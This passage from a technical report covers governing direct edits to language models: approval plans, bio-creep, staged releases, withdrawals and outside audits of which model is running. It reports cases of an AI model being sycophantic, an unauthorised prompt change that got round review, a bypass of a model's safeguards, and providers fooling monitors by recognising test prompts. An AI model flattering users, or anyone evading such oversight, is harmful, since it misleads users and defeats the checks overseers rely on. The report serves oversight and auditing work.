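| Tests | Target, rephrasings, unrelated abilities | All six groups in the test plan for the dose correction, including dangerous capabilities |
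| Earlier corrections | Repeat the target test of each one | Repeat the target and implication tests of each one |
| Release | At once, with notice to customers | At once, with notice to customers and a warning to recheck earlier advice |
| After a failed test | Drop the edit | Drop the edit, or ask the reviewer for prior approval |

The impact assessment for this plan would list three main risks. The model may still give the old answer to indirect questions. An edit may change the doses the model gives for related medicines. Two corrections within the same class of medicines may interfere with each other, because their keys probably overlap. The tests of earlier corrections are meant to detect this interference.

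Under the tier scheme, a dose correction needs prior approval. With this plan, the reviewer gives that approval once, for all reductions that pass. The two-person check should stop somebody from entering 400 mg instead of 40 mg, a mistake the target test wouldn't catch if the engineer had also copied the wrong number into the test.

The zorvadine edit in the sample record would still not qualify for advance approval. The regulator's notice and the lower limit fit the description of the planned change. But the edited model gave wrong answers to 39 of 200 questions about numbers of tablets, and the test plan allows no unsafe answer. Even with the new limit in the system prompt, one of 200 answers was wrong. The provider would have to ask the head of clinical safety, who could approve the edit on conditions, as in the sample record.

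The provider might then want a more lenient pass mark, but it should not be able to change a pass mark on its own, for the same reason that a device maker needs the FDA's agreement to change its plan. Since editing methods often fail on facts that follow from the edited one, a plan like this would at first mostly speed up low-risk corrections. Dose corrections would keep going to the reviewer until the methods improved.

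### How small losses add up

Bio-creep is a gradual decline caused by a series of changes that each passed a test against the previous version. The term comes from trials in which a new drug only has to be nearly as good as an existing one. If each drug becomes the standard for the next, the losses add up. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in medical software, where it is more serious because new versions are easy to produce.

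They call an update from version f to version f′ acceptable if

mₖ(f′) ≥ mₖ(f) − εₖ for every measure k, and mₖ(f′) > mₖ(f) for at least one k

where mₖ is the score on measure k and εₖ is the non-inferiority margin for that measure. The new version may be slightly worse in some respects, but it has to be better in at least one.

Their main example uses sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people whom the software correctly clears), with a margin of 0.05 for each. Each update lowers one measure by 0.025 and raises the other by 0.0125, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next. If both start at 0.8, the scores change as follows.

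| Updates so far | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8000 | 0.8000 |
| 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 |
| 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |
| 3 | 0.7625 | 0.8000 |
| 4 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 |
| 20 | 0.6750 | 0.6750 |

Each pair of updates lowers each measure by 0.0125, so 20 updates lower it by 0.125. The software initially missed 200 of every 1,000 patients with the disease and now misses 325. Every update was still acceptable compared with the previous version, because no measure fell by more than 0.05 and one rose.

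The second update would already have failed a comparison with the original, since both measures were then below their starting values.

A manufacturer can produce such a series without bad intentions, for example by seeking a cheaper version that uses fewer measurements or by repeatedly fitting its model too closely to the training data. Feng and colleagues also mention that a manufacturer might deliberately keep changing its product to make it harder for competitors to compare theirs with it.

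### Which earlier version to test against

Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies, 50 times in each situation. The table gives the average specificity, and the results for sensitivity were similar. In the first situation, a steady decline, the manufacturer proposed updates like those above. In the second, its proposals improved for a while and then alternated between worsening and improving. In the third, each proposal improved both measures by four percentage points over the latest approved version.

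| Policy | Steady decline, final score | Rise and fall, final score | Large improvements, average over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 0.787 | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 0.712 | 0.790 |
| Test against the latest version | 0.719 | 0.801 | 0.770 |
| Test against the first version | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
| Test against all approved versions, with an error budget | 0.781 | 0.799 | 0.753 |

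Testing each update against the latest version failed in the steady-decline case. The policy approved about nine updates, which together lowered each measure by roughly seven percentage points.

Testing each update against the first version prevented that loss but worked badly when the quality of the proposed updates rose and fell. The first version scored only 0.697, so almost any update was acceptable by comparison. The policy approved more than 40 updates, and the deployed model got better or worse along with the manufacturer's proposals.

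Testing against all approved versions did well in both situations. It was the slowest policy to adopt large improvements, but the differences were modest, and every policy that allowed updates ended that simulation at about 0.80. The choice of policy also mattered little when the manufacturer simply retrained its model on a growing collection of data, with the same policies all ending at about 0.95 or slightly higher.

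Testing against both the original and the last modified version, as FDA recommends, would stop the decline in the worked example. It could still miss a decline from a later, higher-scoring version. Suppose the first version scores 0.70 on both measures, good updates raise both scores to 0.80, and 14 alternating updates then lower both to 0.7125. Each of the 14 is acceptable compared with both its predecessor and the original. A test against the version that scored 0.80 would reject the second of them. FDA does ask device makers about performance relative to "previously validated versions", so a careful maker could include the best one.

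### The error budget

Repeated testing creates another problem, because every test sometimes passes a bad edit by chance. If a provider uses a test with a 5% error rate on 20 edits whose true loss is exactly at the margin, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A provider could also keep resubmitting slightly different versions of a bad edit until one passes.

The policy that tests against all approved versions therefore limits the expected number of bad approvals. Feng and colleagues set the limit at 0.2 within a moving window of 15 time points. Each new proposal uses part of this allowance, which the manufacturer can use again once the test leaves the window. If the allowance is divided evenly among 15 proposals, each test can have an error rate of about 1.3%.

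Comparing a proposal with many earlier versions doesn't use up the budget faster. The policy makes the comparisons in order, from the oldest approved version to the newest, and stops at the first failure. To be wrongly approved, a proposal has to pass the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is no higher than the error rate of a single test.

A variant of the policy gives a manufacturer extra budget whenever a new version proves better than the previous benchmark. It did slightly better than the original policy when the improvements were large, averaging 0.757 instead of 0.753, and about the same otherwise.

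An unlimited window would guarantee the strictest control, but the manufacturer would eventually use up its error budget and could never update the model again. With a short window, errors can build up over the years. Feng and colleagues suggest combining automatic approval with a thorough review by human experts every couple of years.

### When the users change

These results assume that the patients and their diseases stay much the same. Feng and colleagues also tried the budgeted policy in a simulation where the proposed versions were worse on average but looked better at certain times. The policy ended with a specificity of 0.632, whereas leaving the software unchanged would have given 0.772.

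The questions people ask a chatbot also change over time. A medicines assistant gets more questions about fever in winter, and a newly approved drug can become a common topic within weeks. An edit tested on last spring's questions may therefore look better or worse than it is.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) relaxed this assumption by letting the population change at every step, even in response to the software's own predictions, as long as no single change is too large. The software may also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty.

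Feng's method runs several approval policies side by side, from very cautious to very permissive, and shifts weight towards those that have recently done well:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−λ × recent loss)

Here λ sets how fast the weights change. With λ = 1.6, roughly the average value in the simulations, two policies that start with equal weight and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 end the round with weights of 58% and 42%. One of the policies always declines to predict, which gives the method a safe fallback. Feng proves that the average loss can't exceed the penalty for declining by more than a chosen margin, as long as the population changes slowly enough. The simulations used a fairly generous margin of 60% of that penalty.

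A version with 12 candidate policies matched or beat the best single policy in all four simulated situations. Feng also tried the method on ten years of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, using a model that predicted which patients would die in hospital. Without updates, the first model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the period, whereas Feng's method kept the average loss at about 0.08. Approving every update would have done slightly better, at 0.075, but nobody could have known beforehand that this would be safe.

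The method is hard to apply to a language model. It needs fresh questions with known correct answers in every round, and its guarantee covers only the average loss, which a rare fatal answer would barely affect. It also combines the predictions of several versions, so a provider would have to run them all for each request and could no longer trace a complaint to one weight file. The option of declining to answer is easier to adopt. If the latest tests raise doubts about the assistant's answers on a group of medicines, it can refer those questions to a pharmacist until the provider has resolved the doubts.

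### Limits for a series of corrections

The definition of an acceptable update needs to be stricter for direct edits. It requires an improvement on at least one measure, but a factual correction nearly always improves the answer it was meant to fix. If every corrected fact counts as a measure, nearly every correction will meet this requirement, and only the margin will offer protection.

Suppose each correction lowers general accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and the margin is one point. If the provider tests each correction against only the latest version, every correction has a good chance of passing, and 20 of them would lower accuracy by two points. If the provider tests against all approved versions, it has to stop before the tenth correction, when the total loss would reach one point. It would probably have to stop earlier, because it must show that the loss is below the margin and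 no test is perfectly precise.

The draft plan should therefore contain these additional limits:

- Each edited model must stay within the margin of every version approved so far.
- The plan covers at most 20 corrections or one year, whichever comes first.
- The expected number of bad approvals over that period is at most 0.2, which gives each of 20 tests an error rate of 1%.

The stricter error rate reduces the chance of passing at least one of 20 borderline edits from 64% to 18%. It also requires more test prompts. For a margin of one point, with 1% of answers changing between correct and incorrect, each comparison needs about 1,300 prompts instead of 860.

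If the provider saved the old versions' answers and reused the same prompts for every comparison, engineers would gradually learn which edits pass. Feng and colleagues tested only on newly collected data, and FDA asks device makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this problem. For an edited model, the safest solution is to write new prompts for each round and run all the approved snapshots on them. The provider therefore needs to keep runnable copies of the old snapshots, not just their hashes.

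A provider can also avoid stacking edits by keeping a list of all corrections and applying the whole list to the original model whenever the list changes, using a batch method such as MEMIT. This doesn't remove the side effects of a long list, and the provider has to test every correction again after each rebuild. But it avoids the repeated overwriting that wrecked the models in the experiments with 1,000 successive edits, and the provider can easily drop a correction that causes trouble.

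When the plan runs out, the reviewer should repeat the original safety tests before approving another plan. The reviewer should keep the best earlier version in the comparison, even if the current version has passed everything so far. If the current version has lost 0.9 points and becomes the new baseline, and the next plan again allows a one-point loss, the total loss could reach almost two points. The reviewer should drop the earlier version only after deciding, with a written reason, that the loss is acceptable.

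## Releasing, watching and withdrawing an edit

After approval, the provider still has to limit the harm an undetected fault could do. It can run the edited model on copies of real conversations, release it to a small share of users with rules written in advance for when to stop, and practise restoring the old version. OpenAI took about a day to restore an earlier version of ChatGPT's model in 2025, but a provider can be sure of reversing an edit only on computers it controls.

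### A trial on copied traffic

A trial on copied traffic shows how the edited model would answer real users, but the users don't see its answers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way to run such a trial. OpenAI takes recent conversations from users who let it use their data, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's answer and has the new model write another. It then counts unwanted behaviour in the new answers.

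OpenAI tested this on about 1.3 million conversations with successive GPT-5 models. The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7. The worst predictions were off by a factor of about ten, largely because the replay did not reproduce the live service exactly. A provider checking an edit should therefore replay the same conversations with the unedited model too, so that flaws in the replay affect both versions.

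The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and a narrow edit may concern very rare questions. If one conversation in 50,000 mentions zorvadine, a random sample of 100,000 will contain about two that do. The provider should replay every zorvadine conversation it is allowed to use, and add a random sample to look for off-target effects. If the assistant can take actions such as ordering medicines, the replay must use simulated tools, or a patient could receive the same order twice.

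### A small share of users first

The provider next gives the edited model to a small, randomly chosen share of users. It should assign versions by user rather than by request, so that nobody switches versions mid-conversation. The remaining users serve as a comparison group.

A small share mainly limits the harm done between noticing a fault and withdrawing the edit. The expected number of harmful answers is roughly

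H = k + p × N × s × L

- k is the number of harmful answers that it takes for staff to notice the fault.
- p is the share of the edited model's answers that are harmful.
- N is the number of requests a day, and s is the share that the edited model handles.
- L is the number of days that withdrawal takes.

Suppose an edit makes one answer in 10,000 harmful, the service gets a million requests a day, staff notice the problem after three harmful answers, and withdrawal takes a day. At full release, staff notice within about 45 minutes, but users get another 100 harmful answers during withdrawal. At 1% of traffic, staff take about three days to notice, and users get only about one more harmful answer. A single day at 1% would be too short a test, because there is a 37% chance that no harmful answer would occur in that time.

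Releasing an edit in stages also delays its benefits. Keeping the zorvadine correction from 99% of users for three days would be hard to defend, so the provider should move through the stages in hours.

### Stopping rules and a rehearsed return

Before releasing an edit, the provider writes a stopping rule specifying which result will halt the release. The plan below is for the clamp that reduces flattery, and its thresholds are illustrative.

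| Stage | Minimum length | Withdraw the edit if |
|---|---|---|
| Copied traffic | 100,000 ordinary conversations and 2,000 with people in distress | A reviewer finds that the edited model gives less safe advice in any conversation read |
| 1% of users | 3 days | One answer encourages self-harm, or complaints about coldness reach twice the rate in the comparison group |
| 10% of users | 4 days | Either of the above happens, or refusals shift by more than one point |
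| All users | 14 days of close monitoring | Any of the above happens, measured against the week before release |

The provider can run the 1% and 10% stages on its own assistant during the 14 days customers have to test the new snapshot. Any tester should be able to halt the release, but only the reviewer who approved the edit should be able to restart it.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If the team tests the complaint rate every day for ten days, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it could stop a harmless edit up to 40% of the time. That is tolerable for a clamp, which the provider can try again a week later. Lowering the 5% chance would make real faults harder to detect.

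Before the first stage, engineers should restore the old version on a copy of the service, check its hash, send it realistic traffic and time the whole process to measure L. They should also test conversations that began on the edited model, because the restored model will still read the edited model's answers as context.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an updated version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT between 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

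The update combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal, a score used in training to determine which answers to favour. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

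The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. However, none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Some users therefore had the faulty version for about five days.

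Afterwards, OpenAI said it would block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the metrics looked good and the only warning came from testers. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It also promised to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

This was a broad training update, so it isn't evidence of how often a rank-one edit or a clamp makes a model sycophantic. But it shows that a provider has to test changes in combination, and that a small trial is of little use unless someone measures the right thing. Users who enjoy flattery are unlikely to complain about it. If users gave the flattery clamp's less flattering answers fewer thumbs-up, a provider following a stopping rule based on ratings would withdraw an edit that was working.

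### Grok's unauthorised prompt

xAI's chatbot Grok went wrong three weeks later because somebody got around the release process. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, according to a company statement that Neowin quotes, somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt of the Grok bot on X. Grok then began making claims about "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and the problem was over within a few hours, as heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports. xAI restored the earlier prompt. The Decoder adds that the company had blamed a similar incident in February on a change by a former OpenAI employee.

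xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but its statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, says that this review "was circumvented". The company promised additional checks and a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and began publishing its prompts. It didn't explain how the person had gained such access.

Stages and stopping rules offer no protection if an employee can bypass them. The program that runs the model should load only weight files, prompts and steering vectors whose hashes are on an approved list, and adding to that list should require at least two people. Publishing prompts would not expose an unauthorised feature edit, because the edit leaves the prompt unchanged.

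### Faulty and hidden changes in 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its programming assistant, Claude Code, that it later had to reverse or repair. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives their dates. None was a direct edit.

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that kept clearing it | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
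| A prompt instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The prompt instruction had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found its effect only when they removed prompt lines to see what each one did and used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic has since promised gradual releases and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release. To separate the effects of several edits, a provider should release them one at a time or assign each one to users independently of the others.

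InfoQ (2026) cites a Reddit user who said the instruction was still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced its removal. One user's report is weak evidence, but a provider can easily rule out this failure by checking the hash of the live configuration after every reversal.

The closest public case to a withdrawn direct edit is a safeguard that Anthropic released with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It secretly weakened answers to requests for help in developing advanced language models. The original system card, as quoted by Willison (2026), said the safeguard would work "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", which doesn't establish whether a feature edit was ever live. The revised version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), calls the safeguard a "runtime modification" and reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures.

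Researchers protested within hours, and Anthropic backed down the next day (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic's apps now visibly send requests that trigger the safeguard to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, and that it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

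Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic. In a service with a million requests a day, that is 300 a day, or three a day during a 1% release. The provider therefore has to monitor the affected requests separately. It can't rely on complaints, because users don't know they are getting weaker answers. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that a company could introduce and withdraw such conditional changes quickly, and that outsiders would find them very hard to detect.

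### Why a withdrawal can fail

Other companies that host a model may keep offering a version after its provider has stopped. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Abraham and Bucknall report a gap of 338 days for one of Cohere's models. These were ordinary retirements, and a host might act much faster in an emergency, but the provider depends on the host's goodwill unless their contract sets a deadline.

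Fixed versions can also make a faulty edit hard to withdraw. The hosting company Replicate keeps old versions available under their hashes, which lets people repeat tests but also leaves faulty versions available. If a provider points its alias back to the old model, customers who chose the faulty snapshot by name will still be using it, so the provider has to block that snapshot or persuade them to switch.

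Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The provider can publish the hash of the faulty file, explain the fault and offer a replacement, but anyone with a copy can keep using and sharing it.

Later edits may also depend on the one the provider removes. In the two-number example, the rank-one edit moved the output for the unrelated input (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 1.4). Suppose an engineer repairs this side effect with a second rank-one edit that subtracts 0.6 from the second coordinate. If the provider later subtracts only the first edit, the repair remains and the output becomes (0.6, 0.2), which is wrong in the other direction. Rebuilding the model from its list of corrections avoids this.

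Sometimes the fault is outside the model. In August 2025, an update to the software that runs Anthropic's models degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, according to *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025). Anthropic had to roll back that software, and restoring a weight file would not have helped.

### What drug and device recalls add

Drug and device makers also lose control of a product once they have shipped it. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by danger. Class I is for products with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death, and Class III is for those unlikely to harm anyone. The recall plan sets how far down the supply chain the recall goes, for example to wholesalers, pharmacies or patients. The company then contacts recipients to check that they got the notice and acted on it. The maker can often repair a device or update its software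 without moving it, which US rules call a correction.

A provider can withdraw a hosted model much faster than a drug maker can empty pharmacy shelves, but it can still learn from the follow-up checks used in drug recalls. For each snapshot, it should keep a list of the hosts and customers that use it, and ask each of them to confirm in writing that they have stopped. If an edit had set the zorvadine limit to 400 mg, the equivalent of a Class I recall would have to reach patients, because the wrong dose may already be in someone's notes.

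### The withdrawal ordered in June 2026

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release. An export-control directive, received at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced models.

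Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* objected that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. By contrast, the FDA must state its grounds and offer the maker a hearing within ten days when it orders a medical device recall.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could do the same, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so. In an administration official's account, reported by Axios and repeated by 9to5Mac, another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Mythos.

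On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, while customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry waited longer. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it had added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. A company that had built a product on Fable 5 had to find a substitute for 19 days, then test its product again. A fixed snapshot would not have protected the company, so customers need a second model that they have already tested.

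Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Like the FDA's recall classes, it is meant to help companies and governments judge how urgently to act. The draft scores how much ability a bypass adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker can use it and how easy it is to find. It leaves out how many hosts and customers run the affected version, which a provider would need to know to plan a withdrawal.

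## How outsiders can check which model is running

Outsiders can detect many changes to a model by testing it through its public interface, often for less than three dollars a year. But these tests can easily miss a correction to a single fact or a feature edit that affects only a few requests. To rule out such edits, an auditor needs the weights, the settings of the live service and the provider's change records. Providers of closed models keep these private, so a full audit depends on their consent or on a legal power to inspect.

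### The chain from test to answer

An auditor has to check that the model the provider tested, the model the reviewer approved and the model that answers users are the same. They can differ if the provider tests a full-precision model but serves a compressed copy, if an alias moves to a new snapshot after the approval, or if an engineer adds a steering vector to the live service without changing the weight file.

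In the zorvadine case, the test results, the approval and the response log should all show the hash e35b…17d2 and an empty list of feature edits. The provider can compare these entries in minutes. A customer sees only the model name returned by the provider's server and can't use it to verify which weights are running.

Abraham and Bucknall looked for this chain in the public documents of nine companies that offer their own models and seven that host models. Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs and safety reports, and four more for hosts. Providers scored an average of 16.4 out of 37 points (44.4%). OpenAI scored highest with 23 points, and Meta scored lowest with 8.

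| Practice | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents how to choose a fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that this version is answering | 0 |

Of the three providers compared here, only Anthropic names the version it evaluated, and even its results can't all be tied to that version. Some of its dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't match these names to the dated snapshots customers choose, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. DeepSeek kept the identifier deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months.

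One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but nobody scored the companies a second time, so it is unclear how closely two scorers would agree. The scorecard also covers only public information at one point in time, and part of Meta's service was behind a waiting list. A low score is evidence of poor disclosure, but it doesn't show that a company has silently changed a model.

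### Hashes and signatures

Abraham and Bucknall found the strongest link at Replicate, which identifies each version by its hash. They argue that a tester who records the hash can later verify that the served version is identical. This is true only if Replicate runs the version it names. The tester can download an open model's weights and compute a hash independently, but this doesn't prove which file produced a particular answer.

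A digital signature adds proof of who issued the file. The provider signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the provider also enters each signed hash in a public log that nobody can rewrite, the provider can't later replace the entry for an edited model. But Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells verifiable hosting, points out that a signature protects a file only until somebody checks it, because whoever controls the machine could alter the file afterwards.

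### Attested hardware

Remote attestation can link a hash to the computer that gives the answers. It relies on a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. A customer can compare this signed hash with the hash of the approved software.

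Weights normally load after startup, so the chip's startup measurement doesn't cover them. The company Tinfoil solves this by dividing the weight file into small blocks, hashing each block, and combining the hashes repeatedly until a single root hash remains. The root hash goes into the startup settings, which the chip does measure. Whenever the program reads a block, the operating system checks it against the root hash and returns an error if a single bit differs. By Tinfoil's own measurements, loading a model takes about 80% longer, but the model then answers at full speed. A provider of a closed model could use the same method to show, without revealing its weights, that they haven't changed.

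*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to safety tests. An auditor's tests run on the model inside an enclave, which publishes a signed statement linking the hash of the model, the hash of the tests and the result. A second enclave serves users and loads only a model with the same hash. Each answer comes with a proof linking it to the audited model and that model's test result. Under this scheme, a provider could not release even a rank-one edit without a new audit.

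Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed Llama model with eight billion weights on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics card. They expect graphics cards with built-in enclaves to cut the overhead to as little as a factor of five. Their protocol also lets a provider audit a compressed copy and serve the full model, with a proof that the copy came from that model. This is a poor option for edited models because compression can undo an edit.

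Attestation covers a feature edit only if the measurement includes the vector and the rule for applying it. Fetching a steering vector after startup doesn't change a program's measurement, so the auditor has to read the program and confirm that it can't fetch one. Customers also have to trust the chip's maker. Researchers have broken into enclaves.

Large providers don't yet offer these checks to ordinary customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed services from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that the technology for attested answers exists, but the companies' product decisions are holding it back. None of the companies that report evaluation results signs them cryptographically. Zero-knowledge proofs, which could prove mathematically that a particular model gave an answer, are still far too slow for large models.

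Enclaves can also let an auditor examine the internals of a closed model. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a project by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain in which the auditor records and steers activations while the weights stay in the enclave. On a model with about 744 billion weights, the enclave made this work about a third slower. The account comes from Tinfoil, whose product the project used. An auditor with this access could compare the live configuration's activations with the approved model's, which is the most direct way to find a feature edit.

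### Tests through the public interface

Customers who see only answers can still detect many changes. The cheapest method, from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests and computes

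S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − āᵢ′|

where āᵢ and āᵢ′ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later samples, and n is the number of tokens. To see whether S is unusually large, the tester repeatedly shuffles the two samples together and recomputes it.

On 290 altered versions of five small models, the method reached an AUC of 0.915. AUC is the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. However, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

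*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the output text. The tester looks for "border inputs", for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and a tiny edit raises one of them by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, where the model samples in proportion to its probabilities, that token's share rises only from 50% to 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so a tester who used to see both tokens now almost always sees the same one. This method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, while the best earlier text-only method reached 0.61 at a similar cost.

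Both methods found changes in live services. The earlier one flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 services in just over four months, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two of the providers the researchers contacted declined to give details, and two others didn't reply. The later one found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services within 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. Neither method distinguishes an edit from a change in the provider's hardware or software. Both studies counted only large or lasting shifts, because an hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 88 false alarms a year.

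Other tests check whether a service is running the model it advertises. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that tests based on ordinary text can fail an honest provider merely because it uses a different system prompt, so it compares the model's choices of tools instead. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the same problem by scoring how unlikely each answer would be from the advertised model. It allows for a shift that affects all answers, then counts the answers that remain very unlikely. This lets it detect a provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model.

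*DiFR* (2025) is more exact but needs more cooperation. It compares an answer with what a trusted copy of the model would produce from the same random seed.

| Method | What the tester needs | Detection | Cost or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | Probabilities for one token | AUC 0.915 | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Border inputs | Output text | AUC 0.9 | $2.20 a year, hourly |
| API-TAIL | Output text and the advertised model's weights | At least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of requests diverted | 200 requests, under $0.16 |
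| DiFR | A trusted copy and the random seed | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit compression | 300 tokens |

The detection figures aren't directly comparable, because the methods were tested on different changes. API-TAIL's figures also obscure the fact that it never detected the previous version of one model, served by the model's own developer, when that version answered 10% of requests under typical user settings.

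A provider that wants to hide a change can recognise the test prompt "x" and answer it with the old model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Providers can also block the cheapest tests, intentionally or not, by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

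### Which edits the checks would miss

A narrow edit barely changes a model's scores on general benchmarks. In *From Construction to Injection* (2025), researchers used knowledge editing to insert identifying facts into models, and accuracy fell by at most 0.18 percentage points, or fewer than two answers in 1,000.

Border inputs are sensitive enough that they might reveal a rank-one edit, but only if the test prompt's key overlaps with the edited key. Chauvin and colleagues' two studies tested fine-tuning, deleted weights and random noise, not factual edits. Small adapters were already hard to detect with log probabilities. One training step with an adapter moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

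A feature edit that acts only on certain requests is even harder to find. If an edit affects 0.03% of traffic, as Anthropic's hidden safeguard was expected to, a random sample of 200 requests has a 94% chance of missing it. API-TAIL might also miss a steering vector that acts on every request, because it might classify the shift as a legitimate difference in settings.

| Check | Rank-one edit of one fact | Feature edit on some requests |
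|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights in use | Detects it | Misses it |
| Attested hardware | Detects it if the measurement covers the weights | Detects it only if the measurement covers all settings |
| General benchmarks | Probably miss it | Probably miss it |
| Fixed prompts through the interface | Untested | Miss it unless a prompt triggers the edit |
| API-TAIL | Probably misses it | Probably misses it |
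| Search of the weights for known types of edit | Often detects it | Misses it |

### Finding and reversing edits in the weights

An auditor who doesn't have the earlier weight file has to look for signs of an edit in the current file alone. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained classifiers that reliably recognised edited facts, but the auditor first had to choose the right fact to test.

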